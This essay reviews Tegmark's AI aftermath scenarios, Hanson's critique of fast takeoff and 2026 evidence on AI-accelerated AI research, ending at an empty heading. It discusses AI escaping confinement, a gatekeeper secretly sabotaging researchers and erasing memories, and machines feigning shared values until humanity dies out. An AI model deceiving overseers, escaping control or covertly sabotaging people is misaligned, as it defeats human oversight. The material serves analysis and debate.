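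This AI's makers gave it a subtle idea of a good life, so it doesn't pursue happiness by crude means such as putting everyone on a morphine drip. It has divided Earth into sectors to suit different tastes, including sectors for learning, art, parties, wildlife, computer games and traditional farming without famines, and many for different religions. Very fast transport lets someone study physics all week and go to a party sector for the weekend. Rules against harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence apply everywhere, and most sectors also have extra rules.

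Tegmark concludes that anyone who suffers in this world does so by free choice, but one of his own examples makes this hard to accept. Two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between jail and leaving the sector forever, which means never seeing their friends again unless the friends move too. Both options hurt them, and they may never have agreed to the rule.

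Other people resent the limit on how many children they can have or feel outrage at what happens in other sectors. Those who want humans to run their own society keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Many people also find their lives pleasant but meaningless. Tegmark refers to Julian Barnes's 1989 novel *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters*, in which a man in heaven gets whatever he desires, including golf and sex with celebrities, and eventually asks for annihilation. Under the dictator, scientists can only rediscover what the AI already knows. Nobody can improve their life by inventing something, because the AI would have given it to them if they had asked.

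The protector god tries to avoid this problem by hiding so well that many people doubt it exists. It is essentially all-powerful, but it acts only in ways that let people feel in control of their own lives. Apart from the hiding, Tegmark says, it resembles the "Nanny AI" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed. In the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could stop an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give an inventor an idea in her sleep. People still make most of their own decisions, though they are mistaken about how much of what follows is their own doing. SuperSummary's study guide therefore goes too far when it calls their freedom illusory.

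The protector god must let some preventable suffering happen so that it stays hidden. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who let some submarine attacks they know about go ahead so that the Germans won't realise their code is broken. Theologians have long asked why a good god would allow suffering, and some answer that God wants people to be free. In this future, the protector god allows it because people are happier overall when they feel free.

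The protector god can share only technology that people can understand and reinvent with a few hints, and it may slow their progress so that they don't become advanced enough to detect it. The benevolent dictator could cure a disease as soon as it found out how, while the protector god might have to wait for a human to discover the cure. Tegmark expects some religious people to like this future because it resembles what they already believe, and others to object that the machine is trying to outdo God.

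The zookeeper is just as powerful but much less kind. It keeps some humans as entertaining curiosities, as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums, and doing so uses almost none of its resources. Tegmark expects human life there to be less fulfilling than it could be, because zoos today suit their visitors better than their pandas. He compares the three machines using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. The protector god prioritizes meaning and purpose, and the dictator prioritizes education and fun. The zookeeper provides food, safety and enough variety to make the humans interesting to watch.

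The zoo could also result from good intentions. Designers might tell an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy while it improved itself. Because this instruction sets only a minimum, the AI could satisfy it by shutting people in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and drugs, then use the rest of Earth and the cosmos for other purposes. Tegmark counts the zookeeper as a "friendly AI", which his glossary defines as superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours. The label doesn't fit that definition well, since few people want to live in a zoo.

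### The enslaved god

In all four of these futures, machines have the most power. The enslaved god future is for people who want a superintelligence's inventions but also want to stay in charge, so humans confine the AI and use it to produce technology and wealth. The prelude leads to this future if Prometheus never escapes and nobody frees it. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for it by default when they work on confining AI, or "boxing". He quotes Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who told an interviewer in 2015, "Machines are our slaves."

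The outcome for humanity depends on who controls the AI. They could end disease and poverty, or use other people as slaves and gladiators. Tegmark compares them to a man in an old story who gains control of a genie, and notes that storytellers have always found it easy to imagine this ending badly.

If rival groups each had a captive superintelligence, the group that thought its machine was stronger might attack first. The weaker side would be tempted to relax the controls on its AI to win, and the AI might escape. A group with the only superintelligence could reduce the risk of escape by using only inventions that people understood and could build themselves, as the Omegas did, but the more cautious it was, the less it would gain. Its members might also destroy themselves or let the AI escape if they didn't become wiser as the inventions became more powerful.

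Even if they avoided both, they and their successors would have to govern well for thousands of years. Tegmark lists four balances they would need to strike. A single leader can act efficiently, but power corrupts and succession is risky. Rules that prevent a faction from seizing control can lead to bureaucracy and fragmentation. Leaders open to outside influence may let the AI change their values, while leaders closed to it can't learn. Goals that drift can turn a utopia into a nightmare, but goals that never change may not suit new technology.

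Most organisations fall apart after years or decades. The Catholic Church is Tegmark's one example of an organisation that has lasted two thousand years, and its critics accuse it of changing both too little and too much. He says anyone who likes the enslaved god future should treat research on lasting forms of government as one of the most urgent tasks of our time.

If the AI is conscious, it might suffer too. It could spend eternity obeying much less intelligent beings, and boxing it would amount to solitary confinement. Bostrom calls making a conscious AI suffer "mind crime".

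Tegmark distrusts the usual reasons for dismissing this worry because people have used similar ones to defend slavery. Aristotle wrote that some people are born to rule and others to obey. John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century American politician, argued that Africans were better off enslaved in America. Others have said that slaves or animals were inferior or had no souls. Mind Matters (2022) quotes an interview with Robert Lawrence Kuhn in which Tegmark makes the same comparison. He agrees that nobody knows whether an artificial mind could be conscious, but he calls ruling this out from the start "carbon chauvinism".

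This history is a good reason to distrust people who profit from a captive when they say it doesn't suffer, but it doesn't show that a machine would suffer. Slaves had the same kind of brain as their owners, and many animals have a similar one, which is strong evidence that they can feel pain. A superintelligence might be very different. Tegmark warns readers not to assume that it would have human feelings, or any feelings at all.

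He considers three ways to keep such a machine captive without wronging it, two of which are to give it no emotions and to make it enjoy its work. The AI researcher Jeff Hawkins argues in *On Intelligence* that the first superhuman machines will have no emotions by default, because they will be simpler and cheaper to build that way. Tegmark thinks leaving out emotions might work, but he also thinks any highly intelligent system with a goal may represent it as a set of preferences, and that these may be enough to give its existence value and meaning.

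A machine that enjoys its work raises a separate moral problem. Most people would still object to human slavery if owners could drug their slaves into liking it. But the drug would override wishes the slaves already had, while the machine would have no wishes until its designers gave it some. People could therefore accept the contented machine if they object to slavery only because it frustrates what slaves want, but not if they think nobody should own a mind.

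Another possibility is to build an AI without consciousness, which Tegmark calls the zombie solution. Designers would first need to know which kinds of information processing produce experience, and nobody does yet. An unconscious AI's escape would also be much worse than a conscious AI's, because if it killed everyone and spread through space, nobody would be left to experience anything. Tegmark thinks this may be the worst future imaginable, because he believes consciousness gives the universe meaning.

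The AI's captors could also let it enjoy a virtual world of its own, as long as it spent a modest part of its computing power on their problems. But this would make an escape more likely, because the AI would have a reason to seek more computers to improve that world. The risk with the zombie solution is instead that an escape would do more harm.

### Egalitarian utopia and the gatekeeper

The egalitarian utopia, which also comes from Brain's *Manna*, has no superintelligence, so humans run their own affairs. It has no private property, patents or copyrights. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so everyone can have as much as they need. Advanced robots make the same true of houses and cars, which are only arrangements of atoms. Robots build what people ask for from free designs, using renewable energy and recyclable materials. To prevent hoarding, the government gives each person a monthly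 income to spend on products and rent. The income covers any reasonable need, and trying to earn more is almost hopeless because robots and other people give nearly everything away.

Brain argues that this society would be more inventive than ours. Neither Einstein's work on relativity nor Linus Torvalds's creation of the Linux operating system was done for money, and many people today are too busy earning a living to be creative. One of the society's inventions is Vertebrane, a network of brain implants that lets people share experiences, or watch a film while the system exercises their bodies. The network can also monitor what everyone sees and hears, and stop anyone who seems about to commit a crime from moving. Tegmark doesn't list this as a downside, but it gives whoever runs the network a power over people's bodies close to that of the dictator's bracelet.

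Tegmark objects to the treatment of the robots, which do virtually all the work, seem rather intelligent and have no rights. He compares them to the slaves whose labour made white people in the American South better off. He also doubts that this society would last. Some people, called Vites, live almost entirely in virtual worlds and seem to have no interest in having children. Researchers are working on ways to keep Vites' brains alive without their bodies, and uploading their minds would be a natural next step. An uploaded mind could keep growing until it set off an intelligence explosion.

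At the end of the chapter, Tegmark attributes the absence of superintelligence in this future to a lack of incentives to build it. But if people will develop relativity and Linux out of curiosity, as Brain's argument about creativity implies, some of them will probably try to build a superintelligence for the same reason.

In the gatekeeper scenario, which Tegmark credits to his friend and colleague Anthony Aguirre, people build one superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another, while interfering as little as it can. People remain in charge of everything else. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a set of one-line summaries, mentions that this world would also have cyborgs and many helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans.

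The gatekeeper might begin by spreading the idea that humans should decide their own future. If researchers tried to build a superintelligence anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. It might use microscopic machines to erase their findings from their computers and their brains, probably without their noticing. Supporters could argue that the gatekeeper would protect people from being killed by a different superintelligence. Some religious people might also support it because they object to building a machine with godlike powers.

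The gatekeeper rules out any progress that humans and their slightly less intelligent robots could never make by themselves. Nobody knows how much that is, though critics would say that the gatekeeper halts technological progress for ever. If people need a superintelligence to settle other star systems, it might trap them in the Solar System. They would then lose nearly everything Tegmark hopes for, since he thinks life could flourish throughout the cosmos for billions of years. If they could spread through space without such help, they would lose much less.

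The choice would also be very hard to undo. A gatekeeper that anyone could switch off couldn't stop people from building a rival, so it would have to resist later generations with good reasons for changing their minds. They would control their own destiny except for the decision whether to build one, which might matter to them more than any other. The gatekeeper wouldn't protect them from other dangers, and Tegmark points out that it wouldn't try to stop them from causing great suffering or even going extinct.

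A gatekeeper may not be much easier to build than a benevolent AI. Tegmark calls its goal very simple, but interfering as little as possible requires difficult judgements, such as whether secretly erasing a scientist's memory is a smaller intrusion than openly ordering her to stop. The machine would also have to keep its goal while making itself superintelligent, and Tegmark says in chapter 7 that nobody knows how to guarantee that.

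### 1984 and reversion

In the future Tegmark calls "1984", after George Orwell's novel, a worldwide surveillance state run by humans, rather than a gatekeeper AI, permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Power lies with a bureaucracy whose rules nobody can change, not with a dictator. People use surveillance technology to keep one another in check.

Tegmark thinks that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology broadly, and he notes that Kurzweil and the engineer Eric Drexler reached the same conclusion. He argues that if some countries give up a powerful technology, those that keep it will eventually become rich and strong enough to take over. His example is the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had not developed firearms as aggressively as the Europeans, and Britain defeated them. This is a strong argument against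 one country giving up a powerful technology alone, but it is weaker support for the claim that this future requires totalitarianism, because the state here bans only some AI research. A ban that narrow might need far less policing than a ban on technology in general.

Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the East German secret police, recalled that he could spy on only forty phones at a time. Tegmark says a state could now record everyone's messages, payments and movements, as the ruler does in his darker version of the Omega story. The state wouldn't need Prometheus, because software far less capable than AGI could pick out likely troublemakers. Tegmark says political opposition has so far prevented anyone from building the full system.

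In this future, humanity survives and stays safe from superintelligence for thousands of years. People miss out on everything superintelligence could have invented, but most don't mind, because the state has deleted the idea of it from its records. Occasionally someone dreams of a freer society, but only those who keep the dream to themselves survive for long.

Reversion gets rid of both AI and the surveillance state by returning humanity to early medieval technology. Conn repeats the book's short description of it as an Amish-style society, though the Omegas force this way of life on everyone, while the Amish choose theirs. After taking over the world, the Omegas run a propaganda campaign about the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. They then release an engineered disease, blame it on terrorists and target it so that nobody who knows any science or technology survives. About 100 million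 people are left, so the disease would kill nearly 99% of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive when the book came out.

Robots then demolish the cities, give the survivors land and teach them to farm, fish and hunt. The robots also remove every trace of modern technology. Once people have forgotten it, the robots dismantle one another, and a nuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus.

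Tegmark says this would give humanity more than a thousand years without worries about AI or totalitarianism. He compares it to the loss of some Roman technologies for about a millennium. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, planners try to shorten a dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000, and Tegmark suggests that the Omegas could instead lengthen one by erasing all knowledge of farming. But he thinks people would eventually either develop advanced technology again or die out. They would have no defence against a large asteroid, and in about a billion years the warming Sun will boil away the oceans. He doesn't mention the mass killing, which is a more obvious objection.

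### Conquerors and descendants

In the conquerors future, one or more AIs kill everybody. They might see humans as a waste of resources, or as a threat, since people keep thousands of hydrogen bombs ready to launch and have come close to using them by accident. Tegmark imagines elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the recently evolved humans could ever wipe them out. The elephants would not have guessed that people would kill them to carve their tusks into status symbols, or that people would use bullets. Humans have since driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct, and he expects that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity even faster.

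Tegmark argues that killing all humans would be far more than 10% worse than killing 90% of them, because extinction would also prevent the lives of all their descendants, perhaps over billions of years and on a vast number of planets. He knows people so angry about how humans treat one another and other animals that they hope something better will replace us. He replies that a more powerful civilisation isn't necessarily a better one. Whatever replaces us might have goals we would admire, or it might just want to make paper clips.

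Bostrom introduced the paper-clip example in 2003 to show that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goal. Tegmark makes the same point with losing chess, a version of the game in which players try to lose. Programs that play it are about as smart as those that play ordinary chess.

Tegmark adapts another example from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. People receive a computer program by radio from an alien civilisation and run it. The program is a self-improving AI, which takes over the world, covers the planets with factories and builds a shell around the Sun to collect all the Sun's energy. The last humans die believing that the AI must at least be doing something impressive, but it uses all that energy to rebroadcast the same radio message. Someone created the program as a joke billions of years ago, and their civilisation has since died out.

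Humans also die out in the descendants future, but the AIs treat them well. This idea comes from *Mind Children* too, where Moravec writes that machines will seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Every human can have an adorable robot child that learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud. A worldwide one-child policy gradually reduces the human population. Tegmark says people might die out even without the policy, because those with rich and entertaining lives might not bother to have children.

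If every couple had one human child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 7.5 billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The people who agreed to the arrangement would not live to see how it ended. Family life might also be awkward. Tegmark compares a human baby growing up with a robot one to a puppy growing up with a child. Both are equally cute at first, but the parents soon take the puppy less seriously and keep it on a leash.

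Tegmark argues that over the next few billion years, the descendants and conquerors scenarios, though many people may feel much better about the first, differ only in how happy the last humans are and what they believe will happen after they die. This is true only if those beliefs are wrong, because robot children that really shared human values would do something very different from filling the universe with paper clips.

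The last humans would have no reliable way to check whether a machine shared their values. Tegmark points out that a superhuman machine with almost any goal could easily make people love it and believe that it did. It could wait until they had all died happy and then pursue its real goal, such as making paper clips. A thousand years would be a short wait for a machine that expected to last for billions. People could leave it instructions, but nobody would be alive to enforce them.

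Someone who cares most about how the last humans live has good reason to prefer the descendants scenario to the conquerors scenario. But judging what happens afterwards requires knowing what the machines want and whether they are conscious. Their kindness to the last humans is weak evidence about either, because they could easily fake it.

### Self-destruction

Humans could also die out without ever building a superintelligence. Tegmark includes this possibility because a lack of technology can be dangerous too. If technology never advanced far beyond its present level, a natural disaster would eventually kill everyone. People might also wipe themselves out much sooner, even though almost nobody wants to.

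Most of his discussion is about accidental nuclear war. Tegmark mentions near misses caused by computer faults, power failures and navigation errors, and says there might already have been a war if not for people such as Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. He thinks the chance of an accidental nuclear war is probably more than one in a thousand each year. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of avoiding such a war for 10,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or less than 0.005%, assuming people never become more careful. That chance is so small because the period is so long. Over one century, the same annual risk gives about a 10% chance of war.

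Most scientists guess that some people would survive a nuclear war. Tegmark agrees that a war tomorrow probably wouldn't cause extinction but says nobody can be sure, partly because scientists have been slow to discover the dangers. They recognised the risk of nuclear winter only after four decades of nuclear weapons, when countries had already deployed 63,000 hydrogen bombs. Smoke from burning cities could cool much of the world's main farmland by about 20°C for the first two summers, and by about half as much ten years later.

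A country could also build a weapon intended to kill everybody. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn described a doomsday device, which would respond to any attack by destroying humanity. The physicist Leo Szilard had argued in 1950 that hydrogen bombs surrounded by cobalt could spread enough radioactive material to do this. Tegmark points out that such a device would cost less than ordinary nuclear forces because it wouldn't need missiles. An engineered virus might also kill everyone if it spread widely before people noticed it.

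His last example needs only fairly simple AI. A superpower builds billions of attack drones the size of bumblebees and programs them to kill anyone who isn't wearing its electronic tag. A rival superpower does the same with a different tag. When war breaks out by accident, the drones kill everyone, including remote tribes that belong to neither side, because nobody is wearing both tags.

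## Could one team take over quickly and in secret?

Several of the twelve futures begin with one group, or one machine, that is more powerful than everyone else combined. Tegmark says his intelligence explosion scenarios share two features that lead to this, a fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome. His reasons for taking them seriously are scattered through the book. The economist Robin Hanson gathered them in a 2017 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, and pronounced himself "underwhelmed". ("Foom" is slang for a fast takeoff.)

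### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark pictures the abilities of computers as a rising sea. So far, people have raised it by improving their machines, but at some point it will reach AI design, and machines will then improve machines. He likes to think of this as the threshold for universal intelligence, because a system that can design AI could, "given enough time and resources", make itself as good as any other being at achieving any goal. This definition sets no time limit, so a machine past the threshold might still take a century to become that capable.

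He also suspects there are simpler ways to build a human-level thinking machine than the one evolution found. Evolution could only use designs that assembled, repaired and reproduced themselves, and it strongly favoured saving energy. Engineers don't face those limits. He offers this mainly as a reason to doubt that uploads will come first. It is only indirectly relevant to takeoff speed, since a simple design can still be hard to find.

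The case for a unipolar outcome depends largely on a fast takeoff, which would leave rivals no time to catch up. But Tegmark has one argument for a single world power that doesn't depend on speed. Throughout history, people have coordinated in ever larger groups over ever longer distances, because better transport gives them more to gain from coordinating and better communication makes it easier. He expects both to keep improving, leading to new levels of organisation above the present ones. He also doubts that several superintelligences could stay in balance for long, since they might merge or the smartest might take over.

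Tegmark admits "a major controversy" about whether either feature is likely, and he spends the rest of chapter 4 on slower takeoffs, multipolar outcomes, cyborgs and uploads. When people tell him they are sure some outcome won't happen, he answers that it is wiser to be humble. His case for acting early depends more on the stakes than on the odds. People learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher and the fire brigade. He argues that this method fails for a technology so powerful that a single accident could outweigh all its benefits.

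### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks the book assumes what it most needs to prove. He reads Tegmark as believing that some single, simple, undiscovered method would make a computer far better at intelligence in general before it got better at most particular tasks. The computer would then need only modest data and hardware to learn any particular skill. Hanson attributes the same belief to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. Because this would make future AI unlike past AI, most other technology and human intelligence, Hanson expected a 350-page book to argue for it in detail, but he found little more than Tegmark's suspicion.

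People don't learn this way, he points out. If they did, children would spend their first years becoming smart in general and then apply that intelligence to particular subjects. Students mostly learn specific skills and are famously bad at using them elsewhere. A month after a lecture, many can't answer an exam question that differs slightly from the example they saw, even though they want to pass. If intelligence is mostly a large stock of particular skills, AI will improve through many small advances in many places, and no single discovery will put one team far ahead.

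Hanson also sees little reason in the history of technology to expect a sudden leap. Technology has mostly advanced gradually, and teams have usually had only modest leads over their rivals. Tegmark himself writes that he has seen "fairly steady progress" in AI for a long time. The closest precedent Hanson can think of is when humans became able to talk, reason and copy one another. Even those abilities did not appear suddenly, and humans took roughly a million years to take over.

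He gives the other arguments less space. A team that found a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but this doesn't make it more likely that somebody will find one. A slow trend towards wider coordination also doesn't suggest that one AI will quickly take over the world. Hanson is clearly right about this. Centuries of growing states and alliances might support a forecast of world government by gradual agreement, but not of a secret coup by one company.

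Hanson doesn't accept the argument from fire either. Tegmark says society sensibly spends more on preventing accidents with nuclear reactors than with mousetraps. Hanson replies that excessive regulation has arguably killed nuclear power.

Hanson and Tegmark are partly answering different questions. Hanson asks how much weight a reader should put on Tegmark's suspicions, while Tegmark asks whether anybody can rule the danger out. Someone could think a fast takeoff quite unlikely and still want to guard against it. One reader of the review objected that Tegmark had declined to estimate likelihoods, so it made little sense to infer them from how many pages he gave each subject.

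### How fair is Hanson's summary?

Hanson makes Prometheus' first weekend sound more miraculous than it is in the book. He writes that it learns to do Mechanical Turk tasks without "vast amounts of hardware" or large sets of data on how people had done them. In the prelude as Nautilus printed it, Prometheus runs on long rows of racks in its own computer cluster, and Tegmark explains in chapter 4 that the team used this hardware to make up for poor software. Hanson's point about data is stronger, because a copy of the web isn't a record of people doing Mechanical Turk tasks. But Prometheus' copy includes Twitter and a selection of YouTube videos, and such material contains plenty of speech and pictures with words attached.

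He also describes Prometheus taking over the news media, education and then the world "over the next few months". In the story, only the money comes that quickly. The Omegas add news channels within a year of the launch, have largely won people's trust by about the end of the second year, and win national elections after that. A reader can therefore find the later years believable but not the weekend, or the reverse.

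Hanson also overstates Tegmark's point about brains. Tegmark suspected that a human-level machine could be simpler than a brain, but Hanson has him suspecting that a design much better than a human mind is simple and easy to find. Hanson's objection to the plot still stands, because the story needs something like the stronger claim.

One reader on Overcoming Bias restated Good's reasoning about machines as reasoning about factories. Someone at the start of the industrial age could have imagined an "ultraproductive factory" that could make any product. Factories are made of products, so this one could build a second, those two could build two more, and its owner would soon take over the world. Each step follows from the definition, but in practice a factory that made everything it needed would lose out to an economy of specialised ones, and the world as a whole kept improving itself. The reader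 thought Hanson was right if intelligence is a mass of specialised parts, but didn't think the analogy refuted Tegmark. If intelligence turns out to be a fairly simple process, one project could carry out the whole cycle of self-improvement, and the fear of a fast takeoff is justified.

Another reader couldn't see which step Hanson rejected. This reader argued that an AI will sooner or later be able to improve its own code, if only by making it faster, that a fast enough ordinary mind is as good as a clever one, and that such an AI could earn money and pay for its own expansion. This is a reasonable defence of recursive self-improvement, but it includes no timetable and would apply equally to twenty companies doing the same thing.

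A third reader borrowed the physicist David Deutsch's idea that people are "universal explainers". Knowing geography doesn't teach anyone chemistry, he argued, but the same intelligence can master both, perhaps by repeatedly guessing, criticising and testing. He sketched an algorithm for this process and expected it to arrive calmly, like a few extra colleagues. Someone replied that an algorithm anyone can already describe can't be the discovery that lets one team outrun the rest. So even if Hanson is wrong about how general intelligence is, he could still be right that one team is unlikely to get far ahead.

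Hanson also argued in the comments that a world with many superintelligences would be fairly safe, since each would hold a small share of the power and the rest could limit the damage if one got out of control. When questioned, he said he was assuming that one small part of the world can't destroy the whole, as has usually been true in history. His questioner called that a huge assumption, because there are more ways to harm something as complex as a human body than to protect it.

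### Impett on bodies, engineering and money

Leonardo Impett's review in New Left Review disputes a step that Hanson doesn't challenge. Tegmark cites Turing's result that any universal computer can perform any computation, and concludes that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Impett replies that the two are unrelated. A computer might be able to run a program that understands the world, but something has to produce that program first, and Turing didn't show that a machine could acquire it by reading. Impett says many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world through Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching things and interfering with them.

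The logic is sound, but later progress has made the doubt much less convincing. Language models learned mainly from text, images and code, and they now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. This doesn't show that a machine could learn to repair a boiler by reading about it, but the Omegas don't rely on that, since they hire people to build nearly everything physical.

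Impett also complains that the book says more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and even less about their role in global capitalism. He writes that Tegmark has "no time" for the practical difficulties an engineer would face in building a superintelligence. The prelude supports this criticism, since the Omegas' cluster is already running when the story begins and nobody in the parent company seems to ask what it cost.

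### Speed

In 2017 this dispute was about a hypothetical machine. By late 2026, AI companies were using AI for much of their own research, and some had begun to publish figures on it. The Omegas' strategy of first making an AI good at AI research now looks like one of the most accurate parts of the story. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

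The best outside estimate of the effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks.

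This surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

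A doubling is still very far from Prometheus. If a transition would take ten years at the old pace, doubling the pace cuts it to five. Cutting it to less than four days would require a thousandfold speed-up, or nine more doublings.

Parts of the work have sped up much more than the whole. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached roughly three times the original speed, and by April 2026 an unreleased model had reached about 52 times the original speed. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. OpenAI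 expects the hardest work to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

Each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. If the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, progress accelerates by itself. Otherwise, it needs more and more people and chips to continue. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

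Naam published this in September, and one of his reasons was that no acceleration was visible. METR's report, which appeared less than six weeks later, weakens that reason. It doesn't refute his main claim, because a weak loop could double the pace once and then fade. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't compare it with Naam's figures.

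### Hardware

Prometheus improves from version 1.0 to version 10.0 without any new chips. Researchers now call this kind of takeoff a software-only intelligence explosion. Testing ideas requires experiments, which need chips, so a fixed supply of chips could limit the pace. But an AI with better judgement would waste fewer experiments and so learn more from the same chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, which gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip made for AI work. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, had the same computing time and the same coding assistant. The best human attempt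 at each problem was the standard for comparison.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the chip time to do equally well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI might develop. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

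They call this a naive extrapolation, and their other results justify caution. The quality of the final answer, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are catching up with the experts sooner and sooner, but they are pulling ahead of them much more slowly. The problems also come with a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

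Companies' spending suggests that they consider chips very important. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres. At $1 million a day, the Omegas' first business would take about 2,000 years to earn that much. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its progress. In August it restricted where staff could run its strongest model, and within a week researchers were using most of the freed chips for other models.

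A much more efficient method could still exist, and a team that found it might need only a roomful of servers. But the companies with the most to gain from such a method are betting very large sums that they will need far more than that, so this part of the story looks wrong at present.

### One general method or many skills?

The evidence on generality partly supports each side. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, two months before Tegmark's book came out. The design is fairly simple, and one model built on it can translate, write code and discuss chemistry. That is closer to what Tegmark suspected than to the separate systems for separate tasks that Hanson described. But because the design was published, it gave nobody a secret lead. It also needed enormous amounts of data and hardware, whereas the method Hanson imagined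 would need little of either.

Progress on varied work has been fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These projects are much harder than the Mechanical Turk jobs in Tegmark's story, where Prometheus could do about half of the task categories by its first evening.

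AI skills are still very uneven, as Hanson would expect. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

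| Time the task would take a person | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. It also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If 60% of a team with agents is worth a whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

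Prometheus would need to be reliable as well as capable, because it works through a long chain of steps with nobody correcting it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate drops below 80%. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes. He considers the objection that some tasks people give agents may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

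Choosing what to work on is another problem. *TasteVal* didn't test this because it supplied the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended work, though nobody knows yet whether recursive self-improvement requires that ability. At OpenAI, high-level planning is a tiny part of what the agents produce, and people still set the priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

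Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether models had new ideas. They had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found no truly invented component in those, or in about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. They mostly combined known methods, as the better AI runs did. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much. The clearest human advantage was in judging results. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

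### How large a lead?

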